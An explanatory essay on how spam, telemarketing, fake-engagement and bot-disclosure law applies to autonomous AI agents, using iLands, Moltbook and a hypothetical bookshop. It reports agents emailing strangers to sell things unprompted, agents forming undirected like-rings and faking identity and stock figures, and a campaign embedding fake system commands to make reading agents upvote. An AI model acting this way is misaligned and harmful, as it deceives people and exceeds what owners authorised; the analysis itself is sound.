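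Tang apologised to Sebo on X and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. If that is accurate, neither iLands staff nor a user chose Sebo as a recipient.

#### Does the act need a human decision for each message?

The definition of "initiate" does not mention a decision about an individual email. Online shops have long used software that emails customers who abandon their baskets, and the shop initiates those emails even though no employee sees them. When Congress wanted liability to depend on knowledge, it wrote that into the particular rule, as it did for misleading subject lines. It set no such condition for leaving out the opt-out notice or the postal address.

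The defence that no human orchestrated the emails is therefore weak against an FTC order over emails without these items. It would help more against a state seeking damages, which must show that the defendant knew what was happening or that the circumstances implied this knowledge. That defence weakened once journalists had published the emails.

The early emails seem to have broken the rules. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay published the text of a $20 offer from an iLands agent called Razzlo. The email disclosed that Razzlo was an AI and promised "no follow-up spam", but the published text has no postal address or instructions for opting out. Smith also thought that the iLands approach did not comply with the act.

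Razzlo found its target through a comment on the forum Hacker News, then got an email address from the company's website. The act treats automated address collection as an aggravating factor that can triple the damages, but only if the message is already unlawful and the website has a notice saying its operator will not share addresses for mailing. Razzlo's behaviour could meet the first condition, but the second depends on the wording of each of the many sites an agent visits.

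#### Who initiated the emails?

The act imposes duties on persons, and American law does not treat software as a person. The remaining candidates for those duties are the user who created the agent and the company that runs it.

A user who sets up an agent to sell research by email looks like any other business with an automated mailing system. But many iLands users create characters, such as pop idols and dragon healers, and may never have thought about email, so it is hard to say that they originated a sales email. They probably did not procure one either, because procuring requires intending to get another person to send it, and the agent is not a person. A user who pays iLands to run the agent may have procured the emails through iLands, but only if the user meant iLands to send such emails.

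iLands is a stronger candidate, since it operates the agents and their email domain. It would have to argue that it only conveyed the messages, as a mailing service does when a customer supplies the addresses. The exemption for routine conveyance requires that "another person" identified the recipients. If the agent chose them by itself, no other person did, so Tang's statement undermines the company's best defence.

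iLands could reply that an agent is its user's tool and that the law should attribute the agent's choices to the user. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, reports that the company's documentation lets agents contact people subject to enabled capabilities and permissions. The reply would be reasonable for a user who deliberately turned on email and told the agent to find clients. It would be weak if email was on by default, because iLands also designed the token system that gives agents a reason to look for customers.

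iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents on 23 October, including 152 that users had brought from outside. For those 152, iLands may well be closer to a carrier.

#### Who was the sender?

The sender must also be the person whose product or service the email promotes. Razzlo was selling research, and *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes another agent that sought to advertise a *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure in the games publication Rascal. An agent cannot own a business, so somebody else must be offering the research and the adventure.

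Sources disagree about who would profit. According to Koebler, users could in theory make money from their agents. As Smith understands it, the agents are trying to pay for their own tokens, in which case the money ends up covering iLands' computing costs. iLands' software also produces the research, and Razzlo's email ended with a line naming the service. A court could reasonably decide that iLands was the sender, perhaps together with some users, though a mention of the company in a footer would not be enough by itself.

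If iLands is the sender, one request to stop from a recipient like Sebo can bind all of its agents. If each user is a separate sender, every agent may write to Sebo once, and Sebo has to refuse each one individually. With the more than 27,000 agents Tang cites, that would make the right to opt out nearly worthless.

If no one is the sender, the company that transmits the emails must still include an opt-out mechanism, but nobody has a clear duty to honour the requests. A court would probably avoid that reading because it defeats the purpose of the act.

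Under the act, when a company operates through separate lines of business and a message presents itself throughout as coming from one of them, that line of business counts as the sender. iLands could also argue that each of its thousands of separately named agents is its own line of business, but this seems a stretch because the agents share a domain, a payment system and a footer.

#### The controls iLands added

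iLands added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that recipients can use it to refuse either an individual email or all iLands emails. The second option gives recipients what they would be entitled to if iLands were the sender. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on sending rates, a way to stop several agents contacting the same person, and stop-contact controls.

Unsubscribing helps only after the first email has arrived. In *Dan, stop encouraging it*, Dan Hon (2026) describes an exchange with an agent that wrote to him on 16 September, after the apology. The agent said it was 18 days old and had made no sales, and it called its message "one more letter". Some agents have since tried less intrusive methods. In October, favour_ilands, an account that describes itself as an iLands agent, advertised its fact-checking at the end of a public blog post, *I checked the "AI agents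 are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, and invited readers to write to it.

#### Emails that sell nothing

The act did not cover some of the messages to Sebo because they did not promote anything. An earlier case illustrates this gap. In December 2025, AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage that lets agents pursue open-ended goals, told its agents to do random acts of kindness. One emailed thanks to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Simon Willison, who investigated the incident, understood Pike's anger.

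emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* describes an AI agent that emailed thank-you notes although nobody had told it to use email. The article argues that email sent without a human-level decision "is almost certainly spam". Many recipients would agree, but American law considers what a message sells, regardless of whether a person decided to send it, so the thank-you notes needed no opt-out link.

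### Calls with AI-generated voices

An iLands agent that phoned its prospects would have faced a much stricter rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has already consented. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under this act. Weeks earlier, calls using a clone of President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary.

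The rule depends on how the voice is made, so it doesn't matter whether a person chose the words or the number. The recorded or generated message must also identify the business responsible for the call at the start. Unlike recipients of spam email, people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

Telephone law raises a similar question about who made a call. The FCC asks who took the steps needed to place it, and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having made it too. A company that runs calling agents and lets them pick the numbers would have trouble denying that it made the calls. Courts may disagree with the FCC, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. But they will probably agree that a synthetic voice is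 "artificial", because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word so well.

### How mail providers identify senders

Email carriers have few legal duties about spam, yet they do most of the work of stopping it. Their method begins with three checks that tie a message to an internet domain:

1. **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
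2. **DKIM** adds a digital signature. The receiving server checks it against a public key that the domain publishes, which shows that the domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
3. **DMARC** connects these checks to the address the reader sees. At least one of them must pass for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails: deliver it, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

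Together, the three checks establish which domain is responsible for an email. They do not identify a person or show whether anyone wants the message. The blog post *What will the next plan for spam be* describes a hypothetical inbox where messages from sales, recruiting and scheduling agents all pass the checks and all waste the reader's time.

The large providers therefore added rules about conduct. Gmail and Yahoo have had requirements for bulk senders since 2024, as Satish M (2026) explains in *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, and Microsoft has enforced its own since May 2025. Gmail counts a domain as a bulk sender at about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Such a domain must pass the authentication checks, offer one-click unsubscribing in its marketing emails, and honour unsubscribe requests within two days, compared with the 10 business days allowed under American law.

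Bulk senders must also keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent. Since November 2025, Gmail has increasingly rejected mail that breaks its rules. The email service Mailgun now warns customers who reach the 0.3 percent limit (Touil 2026, *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit*).

These rules avoid the question that makes iLands a hard case in law, because Gmail counts all the mail from a domain together, whether a user, the company or nobody decided to send it. Complaints about one iLands agent can therefore hurt delivery for all of them, which gives the company a strong reason to build an unsubscribe link, whoever a court might say the sender is. Proposals for cryptographic agent identity rely on a similar idea, that someone identifiable should vouch for each agent.

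Rules for bulk senders miss agents that send only a few emails. AI Village's agent used an ordinary Google Workspace account, and an agent that sends 30 well-researched emails a day from its owner's address would pass every check and stay far below the bulk threshold. Google is starting to control this route as well. According to Touil (2026), in *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027*, from 1 February 2027 agents will have to reach Gmail data through Google's own servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, instead of the general programming interface. This could help Google distinguish an agent's activity from its owner's.

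### Bought followers and fake likes

Agents have also moved from inboxes to social networks. iLands counted 5,210 of its agents as having acted on X by 23 October. The figure includes any agent that had published something, interacted or updated its profile at least once, so it is a poor measure of how active the agents are.

Spam law is of limited use here. CAN-SPAM covers messages to a "unique electronic mail address". Federal trial courts in California have extended this to messages inside Facebook and MySpace, but a like or a follow is not a message to anyone in particular. The American rules relevant to amplification are those against buying and selling fake popularity.

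The FTC brought its first case of this kind against Devumi, a company that sold followers, likes and views to customers such as actors, musicians and athletes. According to the FTC's 2019 complaint, Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. The FTC argued that Devumi gave its customers the means to deceive the public about their popularity, but it did not pursue the customers in this case. Devumi and its chief executive, German Calas, agreed to a $2.5 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended once Calas had paid $250,000.

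In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule on fake reviews that also bans buying or selling "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, likes, views, reposts and comments. These are fake if they come from bots or from accounts with no real person behind them, or if they otherwise do not reflect the activities or opinions of a real person or organisation. Each violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000.

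The rule applies only if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake, a condition the FTC added after criticism of its draft. The indicators must also be capable of misrepresenting someone's influence for a commercial purpose or, in the buyer's case, must actually misrepresent it. A political influence network that sells nothing would usually fall outside the rule.

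### Week three at the bookshop

Once the service's 20 accounts start liking and reposting one another's posts without being told to, each post can get up to 19 likes and 19 reposts, which is a lot for a small bookshop.

These likes are probably fake under the FTC's rule because software generated them. Every account belongs to a real business, but when a bakery's account likes the bookshop, the baker knows nothing about it. The service could fairly argue that the like reflects the bakery's activity if the baker had chosen to support the bookshop.

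The rule next requires a sale or purchase, though it also covers anyone who "distributes" fake indicators. The owner pays for posts, not likes, and the service never advertised likes, but a subscription that reliably delivers fake likes comes close to distributing them. It is uncertain whether the rule covers accidental likes from a posting service, since the FTC wrote it with businesses like Devumi in mind.

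Liability will probably depend on what the owner and the service each knew or should have known. The owner has noticed only that the shop has more followers, which is what she hoped good posts would achieve. She has no view of the other 19 accounts, so it is hard to argue that she should have known. The service runs all 20 accounts and holds the logs. It may not have known on the first day, but after a few weeks it should have noticed that its customers' accounts were the most reliable source of each other's likes. The FTC could argue that from then on it was distributing likes it should have known were fake.

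If the service explains the pattern to the owner and she renews her subscription to keep the extra reach, she becomes a knowing buyer. The rule does not cover the laboratory that made the model as long as it neither sells the likes nor learns of them. The network is also outside the rule because it only displays the counts, although it can see the same pattern as the service and can remove it.

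## Coordinated fake accounts and groups of agents

The FTC's rule on fake likes applies only when someone buys, sells or distributes them. Social networks have a broader rule against groups of accounts secretly working together, which they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook wrote this rule with people who run fake profiles in mind, and it fits AI agents badly because a group of agents can start acting in unison without anybody planning it.

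### Facebook's definition

Facebook made the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" common in 2018. It removed 32 pages and accounts that July, and in October another 559 pages and 251 accounts that had repeatedly broken its rules against spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term in a video that December. According to a glossary by InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, Facebook used it for groups of pages or people that "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing".

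This rule applies whether or not the posts are true. When Facebook took down two networks from Russia the following January, Gleicher (2019) stressed in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that the company was acting on the accounts' behaviour, not the content they posted.

Later definitions are narrower. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) limits the term to efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes policy wording that doesn't mention a strategic goal but still requires that "the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". Meta also has a wider category of inauthentic behaviour, which includes artificially amplifying content. A group of real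 accounts can therefore break Meta's rules without meeting the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

Outsiders found Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior unclear. ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020), a think tank report, called it "somewhat cloaked in mystery". Facebook still used it often, uncovering more than 150 such campaigns in more than 50 countries by May 2021, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

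### Coordination without deception

Coordination alone is lawful and common. A trade union may ask its members to post the same slogan on the morning of a strike, and fans may agree to push a song up the charts. People also post similar things without planning to, as when a joke spreads. Di Marco and colleagues therefore use "coordinated behaviour" for accounts that act unusually alike, whether or not they are authentic.

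They also measured how much influence such accounts have. Using 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election, they reconstructed how 49,331 tweets spread. They then counted the ordinary users whom coordinated accounts had reached directly, and compared that total with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions. The coordinated accounts had little influence. In a second dataset, of state-backed campaigns that the platform had identified, the results varied widely, and some campaigns matched or outperformed what the same number of well-connected accounts would have achieved.

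Deception doesn't require coordination, since one person can deceive others with a single false profile. Hidden coordination adds to the deception because readers treat the number of people who seem to hold a view as evidence for it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members judge independently. Twenty accounts controlled by one person should therefore count as one judgement, even though they look like twenty.

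Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020) reports the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's objection that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree and that most online content is meant to game the algorithms somehow. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can apply the definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior without using judgment. A usable test is still whether readers would judge the posts differently if they knew who controlled the accounts.

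### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

An experiment in 2024 and 2025 shows that much of the deception in a post can lie outside its text. For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, without telling users or the volunteer moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, a model guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts and then tailored the argument.

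Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. They compared the AI comments with the forum's ordinary human comments, so the result doesn't establish how the model would do against people making a similar effort to persuade. The researchers never published the final paper. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

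The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it, so these were not agent accounts. Human review did not make the accounts honest, because the reviewers had designed the deception. Facebook's 2018 wording clearly covers the experiment. The wording in the December 2020 report fits less well because, although the fake accounts were central, the goal was to measure persuasion, not to win any particular debate.

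### How much coordination there was on Moltbook

Every account on Moltbook is supposed to belong to an AI, so researchers have looked for hidden owners rather than bots. The duplicate messages that Holtz counted are one sign of such owners. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of data for accounts that had similar names, were active at the same times or posted the same text. They found at least one of these signals for 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7 percent). The largest operation posted the same message about a crypto token 2,411 times under 136 names.

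Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign, which is more than their evidence supports. They found only 160 pairs of accounts with closely matching activity, or at most 320 agents. More than nine in ten of the flagged agents must therefore have been flagged for their names or for duplicate text. One cluster consisted of 141 numbered versions of the same name, which strongly suggests a single owner, though probably not one who was trying to hide.

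Very few accounts produced much of the heavy activity. Li found that four accounts, acting within fractions of a second of one another, had written 32 percent of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs describes two spam campaigns on 31 January that together produced 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. The same two accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote all of these posts, which made up about 3 percent of the posts in a seventeen-day sample.

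People also seem to have started most of the stories that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six viral themes, such as machine consciousness and the crustacean religion, to the accounts that first posted them. None began with an account that posted on a clearly regular schedule. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from a suggestion built into the platform, and one was unclear. These findings rely on Li's timing method, which can mistake an agent that posts selectively for one directed by a person.

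Zhang and colleagues also report that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as evidence that people were steering most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so the peaks may only reflect when people had their computers on.

### Agents that converge without a plan

#### The same instructions, or the same model

Every OpenClaw agent with the Moltbook add-on downloads an instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes and carries out its steps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used archived copies to find six changes to the file over 40 days, then looked for their effects in 1.3 million posts. Hard limits, such as a cap on posting, changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a numbered step in the checklist. After a redesign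 of the file in March, daily posts halved.

An outside observer would see thousands of accounts change their behavior on the same day, a pattern researchers look for in covert campaigns. But the file was public, and none of the agents' owners was pretending to be someone else. If anyone was coordinating the accounts, it was the host platform.

Agents that share a model can produce a milder version of the same effect. If twenty bookshops use agents that run on the same model, the agents may well praise the same novel in similar words. Facebook's definition doesn't apply because nobody has lied about who runs the accounts, but a reader would still be wrong to treat the praise as twenty independent opinions. The loss of independence that Schroeder and colleagues worry about can therefore occur without anyone doing wrong.

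#### One owner who says so

If one company runs fifty agents and each profile names the company, the agents can repeat one another without misleading anyone about who runs them. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools with clear disclosure and no impersonation might even widen civic participation, for example by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language.

However, the label has to disclose that one company runs all fifty accounts, and "Run by an AI agent" doesn't. Even a complete label isn't visible when the agents vote, because the network shows a post's vote total and not who owns the accounts that voted. An openly run group can therefore mislead readers through its votes even if everything it writes is honest.

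#### Agents that find their own tactics

The best evidence that agents can work out how to cooperate comes from a simulated social network of 50 agents, described in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025). Ten agents ran a political campaign, with orders to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half shared the candidate's politics and half opposed them. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the team repeated every setting three times.

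The campaign agents never received instructions on how to coordinate. The settings differed only in what the agents knew:

- **Common goal:** each agent knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- **Known teammates:** each agent also knew which accounts were on its side.
- **Joint decisions:** every five rounds, the ten agents also reviewed their results and each proposed three tactics. A separate agent then ranked the five most useful ones for the whole group.

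As the agents learned more, they followed and replied to one another more, wrote more similar posts and reposted the same things. The hashtag also spread earlier and further. Telling the agents only who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as the joint planning did.

The audience was simulated too, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a campaign would persuade people. With 50 agents and three runs per setting, the exact size of the effects is also uncertain. The experiment is useful for questions of responsibility because a person wrote the goal, but the agents started amplifying each other on their own. An operator who ordered ten accounts to make a hashtag popular could truthfully say "I never told them to repost each other", but that would be a poor defence.

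#### Instructions from a stranger

People can also use posts to recruit agents they don't own. One of the two spam campaigns that 10a Labs describes used text imitating system commands to try to make any agent reading it upvote and follow. An agent that obeys joins a group its owner has never heard of. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents did so. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 percent of the replies to attack posts of all kinds as compliant and 7.5 percent as defensive, but a compliant-sounding reply doesn't prove that the agent acted. When agents are recruited this way, the author of the post is the deceiver, and a network that suspends only the accounts that obeyed will punish the wrong people.

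### Whose deception is it if nobody intended one?

Facebook originally wrote of networks that exist "to mislead", which implies a purpose. Software can produce a misleading result, but no platform or court can hold it to account, so the purpose has to belong to a person. That person was easy to identify in the Zurich experiment, and in the simulation it would be whoever wrote the goal. In week three of the bookshop example, there may be no one who intended to mislead.

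If the likes were accidental, that seems a good reason not to ban a shopkeeper for life. It is a much less convincing reason to keep counting the likes, because an accidental like misleads a reader as much as a purchased one. American consumer law already separates intent from effect. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a business practice can be deceptive without any intent to deceive, as long as it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them.

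A sensible rule would let platforms remove a false signal, such as a ring of mutual likes, without identifying who is responsible. To penalize a person, a platform would need evidence that they set a goal that made the deception likely, or learned of the deception and let it continue. An owner who discovers that an agent has joined a ring and leaves it running becomes responsible for the deception, even if the ring began by accident.

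Holding operators responsible only for what they know gives them a reason not to look. A company that never examines its agents' likes can keep saying it didn't know, unless the rule also covers what it should have known. That broader rule is easier to justify for a company running thousands of agents than for someone running one at home.

### What the *Science* article on AI swarms proposes

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, examine groups of agents that people build on purpose. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A swarm could promote a consistent message for months without any two accounts sounding alike, unlike older networks of fake accounts, which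 relied on repetition and fixed scripts.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms pose a risk, but they don't measure existing swarms, and they call the routes to harm conditional. They also cite evidence that supports the sceptics. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes some of the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. This is plausible, though cheaper posts don't help if nobody follows the accounts.

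They mainly propose continuous monitoring for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. Like Facebook's rule, this monitoring would check where posts come from rather than whether they are true, so no official would have to decide what counts as misinformation. They expect it to make swarms costlier to run and easier to discover, but not to stop every one.

They argue that voluntary measures may not be enough because fake engagement raises the engagement figures that platforms sell to advertisers. They would enforce the duty by shutting platforms that don't comply out of advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that a government could use a badly written mandate to punish platforms selectively. For individual users, they suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let people hide them or push them down the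 feed.

The article also considers fighting malicious swarms with well-meaning ones, but describes this as unlikely to work because outrage spreads further than civility and honest groups can't use deception or impersonation.

These proposals put most of the work on the host platform. They go further than the European duty to assess systemic risks, which leaves very large platforms to choose their own measures. They fit the accidental groups less well, because a detector that looks for unusual coordination would flag the agents that followed Moltbook's instruction file, and the platform would then have to check separately whether anyone had been misled.

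### What each party can see

A host platform can see when accounts post, whom they like, which devices they use and whether they act together, but it often can't see who is behind them. In July 2018 Facebook (2018) shut down 32 pages and accounts without naming the group or country responsible, and its security chief, Alex Stamos, described public attribution as a challenge for both companies and governments.

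A model developer sees prompts and the model's answers but normally can't see which account publishes the text or whether anybody reads it. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations by the hidden identity or intentions of the people behind them and doesn't mention fake accounts.

An AI provider can sometimes see from prompts that accounts are connected, while the platform hosting them would have to infer it. One Chinese operation in 2025 used ChatGPT to write both a post and the comments replying to it, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The exchange appeared on the platform as a conversation between separate accounts, but OpenAI could see that one operation had requested both sides. In the case described in OpenAI's *June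 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several networks.

#### OpenAI's October 2026 report

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The operators of the Russian campaign mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports helped the investigators because they described how the operators had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it.

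The operators also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know they worked for a Russian operation, and they seem to have written much of its material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. A detector that looked for AI text or fake profiles would have missed much of this campaign because real people produced it.

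The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish and pitch articles by seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI reported that both countries' operators reached more people by placing stories in established media than through fake social media accounts.

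The report also shows the limits of what a developer can learn from prompts. The Russian operators took credit for events they hadn't caused, so OpenAI had to check their claims against outside evidence. It could not identify who ran the Iranian campaign. The articles it found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the false journalists were publishing for more than a year.

People directed both operations, which OpenAI said closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI. These cases are better evidence of what a developer can detect than of what autonomous agents do.

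A developer also sees only part of an operation when the operators divide their work among different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. If someone runs an open model on a private computer, no developer sees the prompts.

The model's developer may see more with an agent account than with a chatbot. The agent software sends the model the feed it is reading, and the model's answer includes any decision to like or repost, so these decisions pass through the developer's servers along with the text. A company that runs agents for many customers sees the most, because it holds the instructions, the logs and the list of accounts. None of the OpenAI reports concerns such a company, and Facebook's rule doesn't mention one.

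### False positives

Any method that looks for unusual similarity will also flag people who are merely similar. In the British election data, an earlier research team had classified accounts as coordinated if they were linked by similarity scores in the top 1 percent. A threshold like that always flags some accounts, even on a network with no coordination. Di Marco and colleagues call these accounts coordinated rather than inauthentic because their data could not show whether the accounts were genuine. A platform deciding whether to ban accounts can't leave that question open.

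Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many accounts when most accounts are honest. Suppose a network has 10 million accounts and 1 percent of them belong to deceptive groups. A detector that catches 90 percent of the deceptive accounts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would flag 90,000 deceptive accounts and 99,000 honest ones. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, and as deceptive accounts become rarer, a larger share of the flagged accounts will be honest.

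With AI agents, accounts can look alike for new innocent reasons, such as a shared model, a default schedule or a popular template. Attempts to detect coordination may also wrongly flag people who write with AI because they aren't fluent in a language. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to use false accusations as a weapon, calling an opponent a bot to discredit a real opinion.

Wrongly treating accounts as coordinated does more harm when the penalty is severe. If a platform stops counting suspicious likes, an innocent group loses some reach. If it suspends the accounts, a small business may lose its main contact with customers and will have to prove that it acted independently, which is hard to do. Statistical similarity seems a good enough reason to stop counting likes, but suspension should require evidence of deception, such as a false identity or hidden common control that the owner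 knew about.

### The 20 accounts in week three

The coordination part of the definition is easy to satisfy. If each of the service's 20 accounts likes the posts of the other 19, all 380 possible links between them exist. Unrelated local businesses would almost never produce that pattern by chance. Orlando and colleagues measured density and mutual links, among other things, in their simulated campaign, and the 20 accounts would score the maximum on both.

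It is harder to say whether the group is deceptive. The bookshop's profile is truthful about who it is, because the shop exists and its owner opened the account. But its automated likes mislead people about what it is doing, since they look like one neighbour recommending another. Facebook's 2018 wording includes misleading people about "what they're doing", so it covers the group if one overlooks the missing purpose. The later wordings don't cover it, because no fake accounts are involved and no one is trying to manipulate a public debate.

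The network can still act under the broader ban on artificial amplification. It doesn't know at first whether it has found a ring of agents or a traders' association whose members have agreed to support one another, since either would produce the same 380 links. It could discount the likes immediately and ask the account holders for an explanation before doing anything more serious.

The laboratory could in principle see each agent decide to like a post, but it receives the requests one at a time, mixed with those of all its other customers, and a like on a bakery's photo of a loaf isn't suspicious. The service is therefore the party best placed to notice the pattern, and it is also the most likely to be liable under the FTC's rule. At first no one is a deceiver in the ordinary sense, but the service becomes one if it notices the pattern and leaves the agents running.

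## Bot disclosure laws in the United States

Several American states require automated accounts to disclose that they are automated, at least when they are selling something. Customers would probably give a bookshop's likes less weight if they knew that an AI agent ran its account. California passed the best-known disclosure law in 2018, but that law depends on what a person intended, so it does little about an agent that decides for itself what to write.

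### California's SB 1001

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate or interact online with a person in California if the user of the bot:

1. intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
2. does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
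3. does that to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Someone who discloses the bot is not liable.

#### What counts as a bot

A bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The bookshop owner's agent picks the books, the words and the timing, which makes the account a bot on any sensible reading. She could argue that the posts are the result of a person because she described the shop and chose the tone, but somebody sets up every bot, so the definition would then cover nothing.

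The phrase "substantially all" leaves a bigger gap. If the owner wrote a third of the posts herself, the account would probably not count as a bot, even though only the agent would answer customers' questions.

The law covers anything on a public-facing website or app, from small forums to large networks. It probably doesn't cover private email, such as the messages from iLands' agents.

#### Intent

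In week one the unlabelled account posts about new arrivals to promote sales, which meets the third condition. The owner may never have thought about a label, so it's doubtful that she intends to mislead anyone about the agent. Even if she did, the posts would not break this law, because the books really have arrived, so the posts don't deceive anyone about their content.

Suppose a customer asks whether she is talking to the owner. The agent says yes and adds that only one copy of the novel is left, when there are twelve. The customer buys it. This is the kind of deception the law describes, but no person intended it. The law applies to "persons", meaning humans and legal entities, and the owner knew nothing about the conversation. The agent service might have told its agents to write as members of staff, which would help prove intent to mislead about identity, but it didn't know about the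 false stock figure either. The laboratory is even further removed from the conversation.

The law firm DLA Piper's guide *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that the required intent may often be hard to prove for any bot. With an AI agent, that intent may not exist.

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred businesses from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). It probably doesn't close the gap, because an owner who truthfully denies knowing about the conversation is disputing an element that the prosecutor has to prove, not blaming the AI's autonomy. Her position gets much worse once a customer complains and she leaves the agent running unchanged.

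#### Platforms and the ten-million threshold

SB 1001 imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms", including web hosts and internet providers, so the social network doesn't have to find, label or remove the bookshop's bot. The law defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States. This threshold affects only the exemption for service providers, so the law also covers bots on smaller sites. Those sites fall outside the wording of the exemption, but this makes little difference because the law's only prohibition applies to the person using the bot.

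#### Disclosure as a defence

The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with. A disclosure in the bookshop's profile might not be enough for someone who sees only a reply in their feed.

The defence would protect the bookshop's owner from liability under SB 1001 if the account carried a proper label, even if she had ordered the false claim about the last copy. She could still be liable for false advertising, because SB 1001 leaves other legal duties in place.

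Customers have no right to sue under SB 1001, but Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use California's unfair competition law instead.

### AB 410, which would have removed the intent test

In 2025 Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed replacing most of SB 1001. In its final form, which CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) reproduces, the bill required anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot:

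- discloses that it is a bot when it first communicates with a person,
- truthfully answers later questions about whether it is a bot or a human, and
- does not attempt to mislead anyone about this.

The duty would have covered every subject, not only sales and votes, and would have applied regardless of intent. If the bookshop's agent had claimed to be the owner, the owner would have been in breach even if she didn't know. This rule suits agents much better than SB 1001 does, because it makes the person who switches on the agent responsible for how it presents itself.

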